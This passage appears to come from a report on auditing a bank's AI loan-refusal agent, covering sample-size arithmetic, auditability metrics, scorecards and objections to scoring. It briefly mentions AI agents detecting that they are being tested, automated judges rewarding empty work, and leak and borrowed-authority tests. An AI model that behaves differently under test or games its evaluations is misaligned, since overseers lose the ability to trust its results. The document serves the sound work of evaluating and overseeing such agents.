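The sample size comes from the same calculation as the highest plausible leak rate. If 5% of Bank A's refusal records have a defect, the chance that 59 random records are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If all 59 pass, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of its records are sound. With 58 records the chance is 5.1%, which is just too high. In general, the number of records needed is:

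*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(pass rate), rounded up

Bank examiners use the same logic. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for its examiners, lets them choose the confidence level and the highest rate of exceptions they will tolerate. If they find no exceptions in a sample of the right size, they may conclude that the true rate is below that limit. The handbook limits these methods to populations of about 100 items or more.

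The sample has to be random. In one of the handbook's examples, examiners pick 24 of 100 loans, including all those most likely to contain errors, and find errors in five. They may report the five errors but may not use them to estimate how many of the 100 loans contain errors. Bank A should still check hand-picked cases near the debt limit, because these reveal particular faults, but it should report the results separately.

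The auditor should sample from the bank's application system or the mail service's list of letters, because a decision that the vendor never logged can't turn up in a sample from the vendor's log.

A test that allows no failures is hard on good systems. If only 1% of records have a defect, the system still has a 45% chance of failing. The bank can reduce this risk by checking more records and allowing a failure or two:

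| Records checked | Failures allowed | Chance that a system with 1% defects passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

All of these tests support the same conclusion about the 95% pass rate, but the bank has to choose one before it starts. If it checks 59 records, finds one failure and then extends the sample to 93, a system with a 5% defect rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

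Five of the twelve criteria require 59 records with no failures. If defects are independent, a system with a 1% defect rate on each criterion would pass all five only about 5% of the time. But ordinary software can enforce most of what these criteria require, so a much lower defect rate is realistic. At 0.1%, the chance of passing all five is 74%.

A sample can pass even when many records are defective. If Bank A refuses 10,000 applicants a year, a 5% defect rate would mean 500 bad records. Regulation B applies to every letter, so the bank has to correct each bad letter it finds, even when the sample passes.

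### Raising the threshold with the consequences

An error in an internal draft costs little because an employee can throw the draft away. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Drafts are fully reversible, messages to customers are hard to reverse, and payments are irreversible. A bank could use such a scale to set both the sample size and the independence of the judge:

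| Action | Records checked, none failing | Pass rate supported at 95% confidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter for an employee | 29 | 90% | The team's own tester |
| Send a refusal letter | 59 | 95% | Internal audit |
| Make a payment that nobody can recall | 299 | 99% | Outside assessor |

The arithmetic is fixed, but matching an action to a row is a judgement, which the bank should write down with its reasons, as it would for the risk tiers in the OCC's framework. Some thresholds should be the same for every action. For example, revealing Bank B's customer data is as serious in a draft as in a letter.

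US regulators already use a scheme of this kind for mortgage data. The FFIEC's *HMDA Examiner Transaction Testing Guidelines* (2017), from a council of federal and state financial regulators, tell examiners how to check the loan data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. For a lender with 191 to 500 entries, examiners draw 59 and review 30 first. If any data field has two errors, they review the other 29. If they find three errors in one field, the lender must correct that field throughout its data, even if the other fields are accurate. Small differences, such as a loan amount that is off by $1,000 or less, don't count as errors.

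The error rate that triggers a correction falls from 10% for the smallest lenders to 2.5% for those with more than 100,000 entries. But the sample of 59 is less strict than Bank A's because it allows two errors, which in a large population is compatible with a true error rate of about 10%.

### The metrics in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues define seven measures of whether one run of an agent left enough evidence for an audit. For example, suppose the vendor's log of the March 2025 refusal had been thinner. The run had five steps that mattered to the bank's rules: the agent fetched the credit report, divided debts by income, tried to send the letter, obtained an employee's approval and sent the letter. The thin log omits the blocked first attempt. The approval entry has a name and a time but doesn't identify the letter the employee saw. The entry for the final letter omits the text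 and identifies the caller only as "loan agent".

| Metric | Calculation | Thin log | Bank A's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate (ACR) | Relevant steps with any entry ÷ all relevant steps | 4/5 = 80% | 100% |
| Record fidelity (RF) | Average share of the necessary fields present, over recorded steps | (4/4 + 4/4 + 2/4 + 2/4) ÷ 4 = 75% | 100% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Phases visible in the record ÷ phases that took place | 3/4 = 75% | 100% |
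| Gap burden (GB) | Total length of the missing phases | 1 step | 0 |
| Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Rules that the record can decide ÷ all machine-checkable rules | 3/4 = 75% | 100% |
| Attribution completeness (AC) | Relevant steps with a full chain of responsibility ÷ all relevant steps | 3/5 = 60% | 100% |
| Integrity strength (IS) | Level from 0 (none) to 3 (signed) | 2 | 2 |

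The phases in this example are assessment, first attempt, review and delivery. The undecidable rule is the one that requires an employee to review the exact letter.

Some of these measures are best read in pairs. A log that recorded only tool names would have an action coverage rate of 100% but a record fidelity close to zero. A log with 90% phase coverage might lack one step or a thousand, and the gap burden shows which.

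Nian and colleagues then define auditability formally. A run *X* with record *L* is auditable for a set of rules Π and thresholds τ if:

ACR ≥ τ_ACR, RF ≥ τ_RF, LPC ≥ τ_LPC, GB ≤ τ_GB, SPDR ≥ τ_SPDR, AC ≥ τ_AC and IS ≥ τ_IS

All seven conditions must hold, so strong signatures can't make up for a missing approval. The thin log meets only the condition on integrity. Three further metrics don't affect the verdict: the delay before the record reveals a violation, the average length of the recovered responsibility chain, and the time to verify the log's integrity.

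The definition is sound, but the bank must supply much of the detail that makes it strict. Someone has to decide which steps are relevant, and a vendor that left blocked attempts off the list would raise its coverage to 100%. The bank also needs an outside record to measure coverage against. By convention, an agent with no machine-checkable rules has a decidability rate of 100%. Nian and colleagues do not say how high the thresholds should be and have not yet measured all the properties together on one deployed system.

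#### The Auditability Card

They also propose a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, and fill it in for Aegis, their own gateway:

| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and policy decision |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation between agents |
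| Which rules can a machine check? | Configurable structural rules, with the decision stored beside each call |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate caller and session, with only part of the earlier chain |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain, level 3 |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery, so an auditor needs outside evidence |

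The card has no pass mark. It is most useful before a purchase, when Bank A can ask several vendors the same questions and treat their answers as claims to test. The fourth answer would worry a bank that shares an agent with competitors, because the missing part of the chain may be the part that identifies the bank. Nian and colleagues suggest that agent software could fill in part of the card from its own configuration, which would save work, but the configuration shows only that someone turned logging on.

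### Other scorecards from 2026

The closest thing to a proposed industry standard is the Agent Reliability Profile by Hsu and colleagues, a working draft published through the non-profit MLCommons. Hsu is a former acting comptroller of the OCC. A profile makes one claim that a test can disprove: the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. It also lists what the agent may not do, the changes that would void the claim, and pass-or-fail conditions called floors. In the example profile, for an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, one floor is that the agent must not invent facts. That profile is valid for a month, or until something important changes.

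Evidence for a profile has three levels. At Level 1 the institution describes its own system, at Level 2 it runs tests, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs them. Autonomy, setting, actions and controls each get a level, and the lowest is the overall level. If Bank A had independent tests of everything except its controls, which it had only documented, its profile would be Level 1. This rule is good because it directs effort to the weakest evidence. But the profile covers operational reliability and leaves out explainability, fairness and consumer compliance, so a lender would still need separate criteria for its reasons.

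*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines scores for behaviour, context, compliance and governance into one index from 0 to 100. The index is a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. With scores of 95, 95, 95 and 40, the ordinary average is 81 and the geometric mean is 77. Bousetouane acknowledges that strong areas can still partly offset a weak one, so certain failures or missing evidence cap the index below the level needed for approval. In a regulated setting, these caps matter more than the averaging. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the index.

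Other proposals are narrower. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) rates a model's work for bankers from 0 to 5 on several dimensions, including whether a person can verify the output and reproduce how the model made it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes an assessment that produces five separate scores and a package of evidence protected by hashes, but the hashes can't show whether the tests were good.

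*Policy-as-Skill* (2026) reports an overall index, but the weights in it are a design choice, so the paper tries 286 combinations of them and relies mainly on accuracy and other direct measures. Bank A needs no weights if each criterion has its own threshold.

### Scoring the loan agent

Suppose the vendor corrects the agent after the examiner's visit and Bank A applies the twelve criteria to the new version. The results are invented:

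| Criterion | Result | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 59 of 59 | 100% | Pass |
| Checkable rules | 59 of 59 | 100% | Pass |
| Current inputs | 59 of 59 | 100% | Pass |
| Real human review | 19 of 20 | 95% | Pass |
| Supported reasons | 59 of 59 | 100% | Pass |
| No hidden factor | Change of 2 points, plus or minus 5 | – | Pass |
| Tamper evidence | 20 of 20 | 100% | Pass |
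| Repeatable gate decisions | 59 of 59 | 100% | Pass |
| Reconstruction by an outsider | 10 of 10 | 100% | Pass |
| Stable decisions | 962 of 1,000 | 96.2% | Pass |
| No leaked data | 2,999 of 3,000 clean | 99.97% | **Fail** |
| No borrowed authority | All requests refused | 100% | Pass |

The average of the eleven percentages is 99.2%, and so is the geometric mean, to one decimal place. The agent still fails, because in one trial a planted loan from Bank B appeared in a prompt for Bank A. The failed criterion has a higher percentage than two that passed. Rejecting 19 of 20 flawed letters is a good result for a reviewer, but a leak in one of 3,000 requests could expose hundreds of customers over a year.

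Bank A should decide before the test what will happen after each type of failure. A leak, a borrowed credential, an unsupported reason or a hidden factor should block the release until the vendor finds the cause and passes a new test. If only 93% of decisions were stable, the bank might release the agent but require an employee to handle all marginal applications.

### Objections to scoring

#### Vendors will game the measures

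A vendor that knows how a bank will measure the agent may improve the score without improving the agent, for example by shortening the list of relevant actions. The bank should therefore write that list itself, along with the rules the agent must follow, and keep some test cases secret. Hsu and colleagues plan an optional benchmark in which an independent assessor uses hidden scenarios that change over time.

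Hidden cases help less if the agent can tell it is being tested, which Hsu and colleagues list as an open research question. Random samples of past decisions don't have this weakness, because the agent made those decisions before anyone chose them for inspection. This is a good reason to base half of the twelve criteria on real records.

#### Checklists reward paperwork

In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) warn that without measures designed for agents, oversight may come to depend on checklists instead of evidence. They propose using a register of each agent's risks to build a bank of scenarios that testers can run.

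A set of test scenarios can look adequate on paper and still miss most faults. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) tested whether test suites can catch a faulty agent. They put five known faults at a time into an agent's instructions, such as a reporting threshold of $15,000 where the rule was $10,000. A language model read each suite and judged whether it should expose each fault, and the researchers then ran the suite. Suites from the strongest model were judged able to catch 67% of the faults that left the agent open to manipulation, but caught only 20% when run. In a retest on US insurance with a newer model, the judgments matched the test results 53.6% of the time, slightly less than would be expected by chance.

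Injecting faults therefore tests the criteria themselves. In a copy of the system, Bank A could set the debt limit to 34% or remove the employee review, and see whether its criteria detect the change. It should inject one fault at a time and also test the unmodified agent. Luong and Sanyal did neither, so their results don't show which fault caused which failure.

When they audited their checklist's 125 items against the original legal sources, they found that 24 misstated the rule and 46 others cited a wrong or superseded source. Another 31 relied only on sources that were non-binding or that nobody could identify or verify. Only 24 had none of these problems, and no person had reviewed those. None of the 180 test suites covered the items on notices to refused applicants or certain other items. A lender should have a lawyer check every criterion that cites a law, and repeat the check when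 the law changes.

#### Vendors assess themselves

Providers largely certify their own compliance under the EU AI Act, according to research cited in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). The paper proposes statistical certification against thresholds set in advance. This doesn't help if the vendor chooses the sample, so the bank should draw the random numbers itself and collect the records directly. For high-risk uses, it should also pay for an independent assessor. Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who would qualify or which conflicts of interest to prohibit.

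A language model that replaces the vendor as judge can also score results wrongly. In pilot tests for *OmniStepBench* (2026), an automated judge gave points to empty outputs and to runs that had done no real work. *OmniStepBench* therefore uses fixed rules to flag suspicious scores for a second judge from a different model family. Human judges need checking too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats a test result as incomplete without evidence that different raters agree. Bank A could have two auditors mark the same 20 letters separately and publish how often they agreed.

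Assessors cannot confirm some properties without special access or the owner's cooperation. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes an automated auditor tested on six fault scenarios. Because of this limit, the test also checked whether the auditor claimed more than the evidence showed. Bank A has this problem with the vendor's training data. If it has only the vendor's list, the scorecard should read "vendor's statement, not tested" rather than "pass".
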